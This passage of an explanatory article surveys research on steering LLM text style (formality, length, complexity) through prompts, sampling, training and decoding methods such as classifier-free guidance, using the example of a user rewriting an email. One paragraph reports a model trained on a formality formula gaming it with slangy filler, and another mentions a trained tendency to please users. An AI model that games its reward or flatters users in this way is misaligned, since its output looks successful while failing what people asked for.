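The output misses the target by 0.10 in formality and 0.15 in length, so the steering error is √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18. She asked only for a formality change of 0.20, so the 0.10 is the error in the requested direction, and the miscalibration is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. The 0.15 in length is the side effect. The email moved √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.335 in total, so the orthogonality is 0.15 / 0.335 = 0.45.

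Other emails would have scored as follows:

| Email returned | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breezy and short | (0.40, 0.25) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Right tone, but short | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Half the change in tone, right length | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unchanged | (0.70, 0.40) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

The measures can give odd results. Miscalibration is the same for the email that went too far as for the one that stopped halfway. The two short emails have the same side effect, but the breezy one gets a better orthogonality score because it moved further overall. The breezy email also has a slightly lower steering error than the unchanged original, though Pike would surely rather send the original because, unlike the breezy one, it includes both dates. The distance counts a miss of 0.15 in length the same as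 a miss of 0.15 in formality, and it leaves out anything that has no scale of its own.

### Prompts, repeated sampling and training

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from sources such as news articles, Reddit posts and novels, and set 32 goals for each. They scored texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The goals were spread evenly across the possible combinations of scores, so an unusual request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one. Their prompts said "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. They sorted the targets and outputs into the same bands before comparing them, so that models weren't penalized for the vagueness of these words.

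The language models in this study and in the headline study date from 2023 to 2025. Among those that Chang and colleagues tested, larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as along the requested line.

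Part of the reason is that the models change some attributes together. When a prompt asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for reading difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the prompt asked for them to move in opposite directions. Pike may have a similar problem, because she wants a less formal email of the same length and casual messages are often short.

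Better prompts did little to reduce side effects. Chang and colleagues tried several on the smaller Llama 3.1, including one with specific editing instructions and one that made the model propose its edits first. Another, a stronger version of Pike's "change nothing else", banned any other change "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural or otherwise awkward". The ban reduced side effects slightly, but it also seems to have weakened the change the model was supposed to make. Median miscalibration was 0.667 with the ban, and 0.444 with specific instructions and no ban.

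Best-of-*N* sampling worked better. The program has the model write *N* versions and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, the smaller Llama reached a median error of 0.404, which was better than any model managed in one attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. So the small model could write better rewrites than it usually did, and at least that part of the shortfall was a steerability gap in Vafa and colleagues' terms. But good rewrites were rare, and each doubling of *N*, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The results also slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same score to choose the best version and to evaluate it. Pike could pick the best of four emails by eye, but she would need a score to choose among 128.

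Reinforcement learning tries to make good rewrites more common by changing the model's weights. Chang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama with steering error as the penalty. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each prompt asked for a change in one of the two. Mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that best-of-128 achieved on the same test. The trained model came closer to the requested amount of change, with mean miscalibration falling from 0.986 to 0.294. Mean orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. That comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the untrained one had returned the text unchanged for 13 per cent of the prompts, which rules out side effects. When the researchers penalised only side effects in another run, orthogonality fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463,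 which is worse than leaving every text unchanged.

The trained model also replaced more of the original wording. The average BLEU score between source and rewrite, which measures word overlap and is 1 for identical texts, fell from 0.864 to 0.529. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had started editing instead of copying. For Pike it would be another side effect, because she wants to keep most of her own sentences, and neither of the two scores used in training would reflect their loss.

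### Two attributes at once, and numbers in place of words

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested prompts that set levels for two attributes. They studied prompting partly because it had beaten many methods that adjust a model's activations in an earlier benchmark, AxBench. They asked three open-weight models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write arguments, stories and descriptions at five levels of an attribute such as humour or formality. GPT-4.1 then compared the outputs in pairs and chose the one that showed more of the attribute. The researchers used these choices to rank the five outputs and calculated the rank correlation with the requested order, which is 1 if the two orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

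Setting a second attribute in the prompt can make a model much worse at controlling the first, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the pair of attributes. For humour in stories, Llama 3.2 scored 0.81 when the prompt set only humour, and 0.36 when it also set a fixed level of persuasiveness. Gemma 3's score for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set politeness. The paper's title overstates the problem for Qwen3, whose score for humour in stories fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. When prompts for arguments set both formality and assertiveness, Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.56 on the two concepts, while Qwen3 scored at least 0.93.

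A rank correlation also doesn't measure the amount of change. Five emails that ran in perfect order from breezy to rude would score 1, even though Pike couldn't send any of them.

One way to specify the amount is to give the model a number. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked small models for a story with a particular formality between 0 and 1, and scored the result with a separate trained program. If the score was wrong, they told the model the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Even with this feedback, which is more exact than most users could give, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it. Without examples, none of the three models could reliably reach the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, two of them could, and the better one ended with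 a median error of 0.09. Larger models did better up to a point, but in a single turn without examples, even a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. These results are another reason for Pike to include an example of the change she wants.

### Measurements on newer models

The commercial models of late 2025 and 2026 are much more capable than most of these. Researchers have measured them with different tests, so the results can't be compared directly with Chang and colleagues', but side effects clearly still occur.

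In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) ran the test closest to Pike's task. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted all 13 in the same direction, whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". They removed contractions and first-person pronouns, and used longer and more varied words. A request to preserve the author's voice made the shift 32 per cent smaller without changing its direction, and was better at keeping flourishes out than at keeping contractions in. So by default these models make a text more formal, which is the opposite of what Pike wants. Her instruction has to overcome that tendency, and any sentence it doesn't seem to cover may become more formal.

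People revise more lightly than models do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares the vocabulary of essays before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when the mix of words stays the same. Most human revisions score 0.2 to 0.3, while those by a Claude Haiku model average 0.476. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) also found that models scatter their edits and often change the meaning, while people group related changes into one edit that preserves it. They trained a model to suggest edits sentence by sentence, so the user can accept or reject each one. With a tool like that, Pike could take the new first sentence and keep her apology as it was.

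Side effects are easier to measure in code, where researchers can break a working program in a known way and compare a model's repair with the smallest possible one. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), GPT-5.5 fixed 82 per cent of the programs at its higher reasoning setting, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also had a high success rate, so a model can be capable and still make small edits.

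Newer models also have trouble with small steps. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for five answers to the same scientific question, each more complex than the last. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46 per cent of the questions. Five answers in random order would do this less than 1 per cent of the time, but a slider built on this model would still often move the text the wrong way. Length rose much more consistently, so the models seem to have treated "more complex" largely as "longer".

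The word "slightly" may not mean less than "somewhat" to a model. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5 that some architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, then varied the adverb. The model had to answer with a percentage. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50 per cent, and "moderately" typically produced 45. When the prompt gave the current figure as 75 per cent, all ten adverbs tested typically led to 80. Choosing a tone is a different task from choosing a percentage, but if it works similarly, Pike would gain nothing by replacing "slightly" with "somewhat", and the result would depend more on how formal her draft already was. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports more generally that control gets worse as the goal becomes more specific.

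### Whether the formulas measure what a writer means

All of these results depend on the scores. Chang and colleagues chose simple formulas because anyone can check them, and they don't claim that the formulas are authoritative. Length is a word count. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. For formality they used a formula by Heylighen and Dewaele:

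*F* = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is a percentage of the words in the text. The idea is that informal language relies on context, as in "I'll do it then", while formal language spells things out with nouns.

In Pike's own example, the formula rates the less formal sentence as more formal. Her original sentence, "We regret to inform you that we must postpone the delivery…", has 23 words. Ten count towards formality and eight against it, which gives a score of 54. The version she wants, "We're sorry to say that we have to move the delivery…", has 24 words if "we're" counts as two. Eleven count towards formality and seven against it, which gives a score of 58. The score rises because "sorry" is an adjective and the pronoun "you" is gone. On Chang and colleagues' scale, that is a rise of about 0.14, when Pike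 wanted a fall of 0.20.

Accidents like this probably average out in longer texts. Chang and colleagues used no texts shorter than 50 words, and their length scale starts at 78, so Pike's email would score 0 for length before and after almost any edit. She would need her own scale, as in the worked example.

Training on a formula can also teach a model to satisfy the formula and little else. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which the trained Llama had to make a news story less formal. It produced phrases such as "all like super angry at this guy", and the formality score fell by 17 points, largely because the rewrite was full of adverbs and interjections. The rewrite was a success by that score, but Pike could not send Mr Barnes anything in that style. The filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which made the text harder to read according to Flesch-Kincaid.

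As a check, Chang and colleagues had the small Llama 3.1 model compare originals with rewrites. It agreed with the formality formula about which was more formal in 73 per cent of cases. Agreement on length was 84 per cent, but the model was asked which version was more "verbose", and a long text isn't always verbose. Because the model is small, it isn't clear whether it or the formula was wrong when they disagreed.

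Panigrahi and August instead chose their measures by letting 16 people adjust the complexity of answers with a slider and asking about the results. All 16 wanted less jargon in the simpler versions, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted less text, so the researchers measured all three. They left Flesch-Kincaid out of their main results because earlier research had found it unreliable.

Pike could do something similar on a small scale. She has the original sentence and has written the one she wants, so she could ask a colleague whether the model's sentence is more or less formal than each of them. If it is less formal than both, the model has made it too informal. Any program that highlights the differences between two texts will show her whether the model has also rewritten the apology.

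## Why a prompt controls the text only indirectly

The model receives Pike's request in the same sequence of tokens as her draft and anything else in the chat, and it uses all of them to predict the next token. Her request can change the email only by changing those predictions.

### A prompt is evidence about the text to come

A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, a paper about a model with a separate input for control, makes the consequences easier to see. If text comes in different kinds, *f*, such as formal and informal, then

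*p*(next token | context) = Σ<sub>f</sub> *p*(next token | context, *f*) × *p*(*f* | context)

The first factor is how likely the token would be in a text of kind *f*. The second is how likely the text is to be of kind *f*, given the context, which is everything the model has read and written so far. Researchers call this second probability a belief, although the model need not store it as a number.

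Suppose "Hey" has a probability of 0.50 as the first word of an informal email and 0.02 as the first word of a formal one. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the email being informal, the probability of "Hey" is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.45. Pike then pastes in her long, stiff correspondence with Mr Barnes, and the probability that the email is informal drops to 0.3. The probability of "Hey" becomes 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.16. "Hey" is now little more than a third as likely, although neither her instruction nor what the model has learned about informal emails has changed.

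Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, where a few Reddit-like sentences could switch it into a "Reddit mode". The belief, they write, "belongs to whoever writes the context". Pike writes only part of her context. Mr Barnes wrote half of the correspondence, the company running the chatbot may have added standing instructions, and the model wrote any earlier drafts. Even a prompt containing only her request and her email gives conflicting evidence, because "less formal" is evidence for informal text and "We regret to inform you" is evidence for formal text. Companies train their models to follow instructions, which presumably gives her request far more weight than its few words would otherwise have, but it still has to outweigh the rest of the context.

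The formula also suggests one reason prompts have side effects. When the model assigns a higher probability to "informal", other common features of informal emails also become more likely, including brevity. So the same shift that replaces "We regret to inform you" may also end the email a sentence earlier and leave out one of the dates.

The formula follows from ordinary probability theory and would hold for any way of sorting text into kinds. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models behave as if they were inferring the kind of text from the context.

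### Why instructions fade over a conversation

If instructions compete with other text, they should weaken as the other text accumulates. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own standing instruction, such as "Always reply in French" or an order to be joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a fixed test question, and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates the probability that the text is in French.

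Across 200 such conversations, the chatbot LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less as the conversation went on, and GPT-3.5 also drifted. LLaMA2 gradually began to follow the other speaker's instruction as well, although it had seen only the messages that instruction produced. A run of joyful messages, for example, is evidence that the conversation is a joyful one.

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause of the drift lies in attention, the step in each layer that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In one part of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention going to the standing instruction stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that the drop and the drift happen together, but a method that boosts attention to the instruction compared well with two alternatives, which gives the idea some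 support.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (October 2026) instead treats lapses in style and format as a failure to apply an instruction that the model can still find, and tests whether models drop instructions to accommodate the user. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the evidence and favours attention as the explanation, but suggests that a trained tendency to please may make the lapses worse.

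Newer models still seem to drift towards their usual manner. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models over 100 turns. Sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT became much less hostile, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the style best. Versions told to be cold became warmer in all three. If formality works the same way, a long session on the four hundred emails would drift back towards the formal style that van Nuenen found in models' rewrites. More direct controls can also fade. *DIAL* (2026) adjusts the model's activations at every token, but its effect still weakens over ten turns.

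A conversation can also go wrong because the user gives the instruction in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into several short messages. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested averaged 90 per cent when they received the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when it came in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. When the instruction was split, the models' best attempts were only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much wider.

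Laban and colleagues found that the models tried to give a final answer too early, guessed at details the user had not yet given, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong attempts. In terms of the formula, a bad first draft becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for more text like it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that the problem is a breakdown in communication between user and model, not a loss of ability in the models. They added a program that rewrites the user's vague messages as explicit instructions, which recovered much of the lost performance.

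Both explanations lead to the same advice for Pike. If the first reply is too breezy and she types "a bit more formal than that", the breezy email stays in the context, so she would probably do better to open a new chat and paste in one complete request.

### Why "slightly" has no fixed size

Evidence changes a belief by multiplying its odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose the words "slightly less formal" triple the odds that the coming text is informal. How much that changes the email depends on the belief at the start:

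| Belief in "informal", before → after | Probability of "Hey", before → after |
|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.26 → 0.38 |
| 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.48 |

The same words add 12 percentage points in the middle row and only 3 or 4 in the others. A graph of belief against evidence is therefore S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape in real models. They gave Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion weights, up to 128 example answers in the character of, say, a narcissist. They then asked whether a given statement was something the model would say, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the character. In some runs they also added a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations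 that pushes its text towards a property. Their account treats examples as evidence and the vector as a change in the belief the model starts with, and the two simply add up:

log odds of the character = *b* + *γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup> + *am*

Here *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the steering strength. The other letters are constants fitted to the model's answers: *b* sets the starting belief, *γ* sets how much weight the examples get, *a* sets how much weight the vector gets, and *α* makes each example count less than the one before.

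The equation, fitted at some steering strengths, was used to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five characters. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take to make the model adopt a character, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that number, one or two more examples can change the answers abruptly.

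This is good evidence for the belief account, but it covers a narrow range of behaviour. The answers were yes or no, the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the equation describes averages over many questions. In one model, Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect. Nobody has shown that the equation predicts the formality of an email.

An intermediate level of formality is also hard to get by prompting, because the text soon settles towards either formal or informal. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the email being informal opens with "Hey" about a quarter of the time. That opening then serves as further evidence, raising the probability to 0.96. Any other opening lowers it to 0.34.

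The model can avoid this only if it can recognise "slightly less formal than this draft" as a distinct kind of text. Capable models probably can to some extent. Pike's before-and-after pair about the overdue invoice helps because it is evidence for that particular kind, while the word "slightly" fits many kinds.

### What prompts can and cannot reach

Several researchers have tried to prove where the limits of prompting lie, and their results look contradictory until one compares the assumptions.

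The result most favorable to prompting comes from Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024). *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that can compute anything a computer can if it gets the right prompt. The prompt spells out a program in simple steps, such as moving along a tape or writing a 1, and the transformer carries them out one by one in its written reasoning. But Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer for the purpose, and they assumed exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and as many reasoning steps as the program needs. So there is no limit in principle to what a prompt can make a transformer compute, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any model that Pike can use.

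Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested how well prompts can control a real model's next token. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and had a program search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. The search succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model rated most probable. When targets were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time for one model, Falcon-7B. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

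These figures are minimums, since a better search might find more. However, they cover only one token of output, and the program could use gibberish in its prompts. Pike needs several dozen tokens and wants to write her prompt in English.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer. If the existing text shifts the layer's output too far from the desired output, no prompt of a given length can correct it. The largest shift a prompt can correct grows in proportion to the prompt's length. This is consistent with the idea that instructions compete with other text.

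A longer prompt isn't always better, though. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prompt much shorter than the task usually won't help a model that couldn't already do the task. A prompt much longer than the task tends to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer, taken from the prompt, to every question with the same length and ending. The paper recommends keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

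Yu and colleagues also proved that no fixed model can do every possible task with prompts of reasonable length. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, who set no limit on length. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A program like GEPA can still find a good prompt, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. A prompt that did well on a set of examples will reliably do well on new ones only if there are roughly more examples than tokens in the prompt. By that standard, Pike's 20 old emails would be too few to show that a hundred-word prompt will reliably work on new emails.

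*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares ordinary prompts with two trained substitutes. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. A soft prompt replaces the lists for real tokens with lists found by training, which need not correspond to any words. Prefix-tuning adds such lists in every layer. Soft prompts can do everything ordinary prompts can and more, and prefix-tuning can do everything soft prompts can and more. With one ordinary token as its prompt, LLaMA-7B can produce at most 32,000 different texts, one for each token in its vocabulary, and in practice it produced 24,426. By varying a single soft token, the researchers found 46,812 different texts and had not exhausted the possibilities.

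Even prefix-tuning has a limit, which applies to ordinary prompts too. Let *A<sub>ij</sub>* be the attention that token *i* pays to token *j* without a prefix, and let *s* be the share of its attention that goes to the prefix once there is one. The new attention is

*A′<sub>ij</sub>* = *A<sub>ij</sub>* (1 − *s*)

Suppose "chairs" gives 0.6 of its attention to "forty" and 0.2 to "delivery". If a prefix takes half the attention, these fall to 0.3 and 0.1, but the ratio is still three to one. The prefix also adds a shift in a direction that doesn't depend on the text. Petrov and colleagues trained a small model to sort numbers in ascending order. They could not get it to sort in descending order with a prefix, but retraining its weights worked. They conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it a skill that needs new patterns of attention.

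The formula is exact only for a layer whose inputs the prefix hasn't changed, such as the first. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly, so their weakness may have another cause. In any case, a chat model has learned from a huge number of informal emails, so it has the skill Pike is asking for.

A model's training also sets some of the limits on prompts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. A prompt showing past tosses can narrow its predictions to those for a single bias. No prompt can make it predict perfectly for a coin that always has one of two particular biases, and the soft prompts the researchers tried also failed. Yet *Training-Free Universal Approximation by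 Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that soft prompts can make even an untrained attention layer approximate a very broad class of functions. Those prompts have to be built for the purpose and may need to be long or contain very large numbers.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector to a model's activations almost surely puts the model into a state that no prompt produces. There are finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, and each leads to one point in a continuous space of activations. Adding a vector moves the model off one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero. Even a vector chosen to reach another prompt's point at one token will miss at the next.

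The proof assumes that the model's calculations are smooth and unrounded and that its weights began as random numbers, as they do in practice. It also covers only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt could come close to a steered state, and a close state might well produce the same email.

Mishra and colleagues see their result as an objection to Bigelow and colleagues. They argue that prompts and steering vectors cannot be the same mechanism if they lead to different internal states. But Bigelow and colleagues predicted the model's answers, and different internal states can give similar answers. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, a prompt with dozens of examples changed the model's answers much as steering did, while moving its activations further from those produced by steering.

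### The case for simply asking

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, doubts that more direct controls offer much. He argues that prompt tokens also change a model's activations, and that rewording a prompt gives "extremely fine-grained control" over them. Asking for longer answers, for example, is easier than finding and applying a steering vector. Goedecke expects that prompts can do most of what steering does, and that more ambitious goals, such as making a model more intelligent, need training. The AxBench results support this view.

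Goedecke later added readers' point that steering can change some trained-in behaviour that prompts cannot. Formality is easier to change, and a prompt is usually enough.

Holtzman and Tan defend prompting on scientific grounds. They compare a language model to an organism that nobody designed, and prompting to the study of its behaviour. They argue that if people met an intelligent alien species, playing simple card games with it would teach them things that dissection would not. But they accept that prompts are less precise than methods that work on activations.

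These arguments strongly counter the claim that prompting is indirect because it acts from a distance. A prompt's tokens enter at the first layer and influence every later step. A user who changes the activations or the next-token distribution skips some of those steps but still only alters probabilities. To put "We're sorry to say" into the email fully directly, the user would have to type it.

Prompting is also indirect because its results are hard to predict, though the evidence on this is mixed. Bigelow and colleagues predicted average behaviour very accurately, so a model's response to its context is not inherently erratic. But they needed many measurements to fit their equation, and Pike wants to know what will happen to one email. An effect can be large in a single case even if it vanishes on average, as with politeness in Meincke and colleagues' test. Better models may well reduce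 this problem.

Prompting is also indirect because it lacks a graded scale, a problem Lee complained of and better models won't fix. The closest substitute within a prompt is the number of examples, but adding more mostly makes the model more likely to write in the style they show.

A numeric control would give her a setting to adjust, but she would still have to learn what the numbers do, because the effect of steering strength also followed an S-shaped curve in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. The effect grew roughly evenly at small settings and then tapered off, so going from 0 to 1 could change an email noticeably, while going from 2 to 3 could hardly change it at all.

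## Changing the probabilities of the next token

A developer can also steer a model after it has read the prompt, by changing the next-token distribution before the decoding program picks a token. The usual settings give only coarse control, and companies have been withdrawing several of them. Classifier-free guidance lets the developer set the strength of an instruction with a number, on a graded scale that wording can't provide.

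### What the usual settings change

Temperature and top-p change the probabilities of the next token without taking into account what the tokens mean. Temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely, so no temperature setting can make "'re" more likely than "regret" after "We" if the model assigns "regret" a higher probability.

Top-p rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If *V* is the list of those tokens, each token *i* on it gets

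*p′<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j in V</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*

and every other token gets zero. In the earlier example, where a total of 0.9 removes "'re", "regret" rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and "are" from 0.30 to 0.33. Top-p therefore tends to preserve the model's usual manner, because it removes whatever the model is least likely to write. Top-k is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens.

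Token bias lets a developer add a number to the scores of chosen tokens at every step. Adding *b* to a token's score multiplies its odds by e<sup>b</sup>, so a bias of 2 would raise the probability of "'re" from 0.10 to 0.45. Token bias is good for banning words but not for setting a tone, because formality depends on how words combine. If Pike banned "regret", the model might write "We are sorry to inform you", which is almost as formal.

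Constrained decoding forces the output to follow a grammar, a set of rules the developer supplies to define which texts are valid. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest. Developers mostly use it to get output that other software can read, such as JSON, a standard data format. It could also help with the second half of Pike's request, since a grammar could require "forty chairs", "Tuesday 9 June" and "Thursday 11 June" to appear word for word. It couldn't make the text "slightly less formal", because a grammar needs exact rules and there are none for that.

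Writing the start of the model's reply comes closest to controlling tone, because an informal greeting makes an informal email more likely. Pike would still have to find an opening that was informal to the right degree, which is much the same problem as finding the right prompt.

The newer settings work at a higher level than token probabilities. Besides effort, OpenAI has offered a verbosity setting, which controls how much the model writes. A developer's API request in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* sets it to "low". A company could presumably offer a formality setting too.

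### What the newest models accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer forced formats and some control over reasoning. OpenAI calls its forced formats Structured Outputs and supports them throughout the GPT-6 family. Anthropic offers structured outputs with Claude Fable 5.2, except to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* calls Google's version of the effort setting "thinking level".

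Temperature, top-p and token probabilities are less widely available. In the GPT-6 family, only GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still support them with reasoning off. OpenAI wrote these rules before releasing GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably doesn't support these options, since GPT-6 Astra doesn't.

Access to token probabilities has been inconsistent, even on models that should return them. In the forum thread, a request for the 20 most probable tokens worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4 mini, even though reasoning was off. An unofficial reference, mixaill76's *openai chat completions*, lists token bias among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject.

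Anthropic restricted temperature and top-p in Fable 5.1 too. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for using the model through Amazon's cloud service, temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and a request can't include both, so in practice developers can't adjust either setting.

Google's change is easier to miss. According to Schmalbach, a software developer who summarises Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignore those settings, and the vendor EvoLink warns that no error appears. A developer could lower the temperature, get a different email because decoding is random anyway, and conclude that the setting had worked. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sends all three settings to a related model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google has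 deprecated these settings, so Gemini 4 probably ignores them too.

EvoLink also reports that Google's newer models reject a request that ends with the beginning of the model's reply, as Fable 5.2 does. With those models, a user can follow Google's advice to supply the first lines of an answer only by putting them in the user's message, and the model may not continue from them.

These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models. Anyone who runs one also runs the decoding program and can change the probabilities however they like.

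### Classifier-free guidance, step by step

Classifier-free guidance compares what the model would write with an instruction and without it, and then exaggerates or shrinks the difference. For Pike's email it would work like this:

1. The program prepares two prompts. One asks the model to rewrite the email so that it is less formal. The other is identical but doesn't mention formality.
2. It runs the model on both prompts and gets two next-token distributions, *p*<sub>with</sub> and *p*<sub>without</sub>.
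3. It combines the two probabilities of each token using the formula below, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws a token from the combined distribution, adds it to both texts, and returns to step 2.

The formula is

*p<sub>a</sub>*(token) ∝ *p*<sub>without</sub>(token)<sup>1−*a*</sup> × *p*<sub>with</sub>(token)<sup>*a*</sup>

where *a* is the steering strength. At *a* = 0 the instruction has no effect, and *a* = 1 is ordinary prompting. Values in between weaken the instruction, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values push the text the opposite way.

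Suppose the email can begin only with "Dear", "Hello" or "Hey". Their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 without the instruction, and 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 with it. For "Hey" at *a* = 2, the formula gives 0.10<sup>−1</sup> × 0.40<sup>2</sup> = 1.6. "Hello" gets 0.53 and "Dear" 0.07, so after rescaling, "Hey" has a probability of 1.6 / 2.2, or 0.73. Other strengths give:

| Strength *a* | Dear | Hello | Hey |
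|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0 (no instruction) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 1 (ordinary prompting) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Changing the temperature could not have separated "Hello" from "Hey", because they are equally likely with the instruction and would stay equal at every temperature. Guidance separates them because the instruction made "Hey" four times as likely but "Hello" only a third more likely. Guidance also doesn't change predictions that the instruction doesn't affect. If both prompts give "June" a probability of 0.97 after "Tuesday 9", it stays at 0.97 whatever the guidance strength, whereas a high temperature would make a wrong month more likely.

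Equal increases in *a* also multiply the odds by equal factors, at least for a single token. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "Hey" against "Dear" by 12. Pike could leave out the adverb, ask for "less formal", and set *a* to 0.5.

However, zero on this scale is what the model writes when asked for a rewrite with no mention of tone, not Pike's own draft. Van Nuenen found that such rewrites tend to be more formal than the original, so at a low strength Pike might get an email stiffer than her draft.

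The name comes from image generation, where an earlier method used a separate classifier to judge how well a picture fitted its description. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method to text. Their derivation starts from the version with a classifier:

*p<sub>a</sub>*(text) ∝ *p*(text) × *p*(instruction | text)<sup>*a*</sup>

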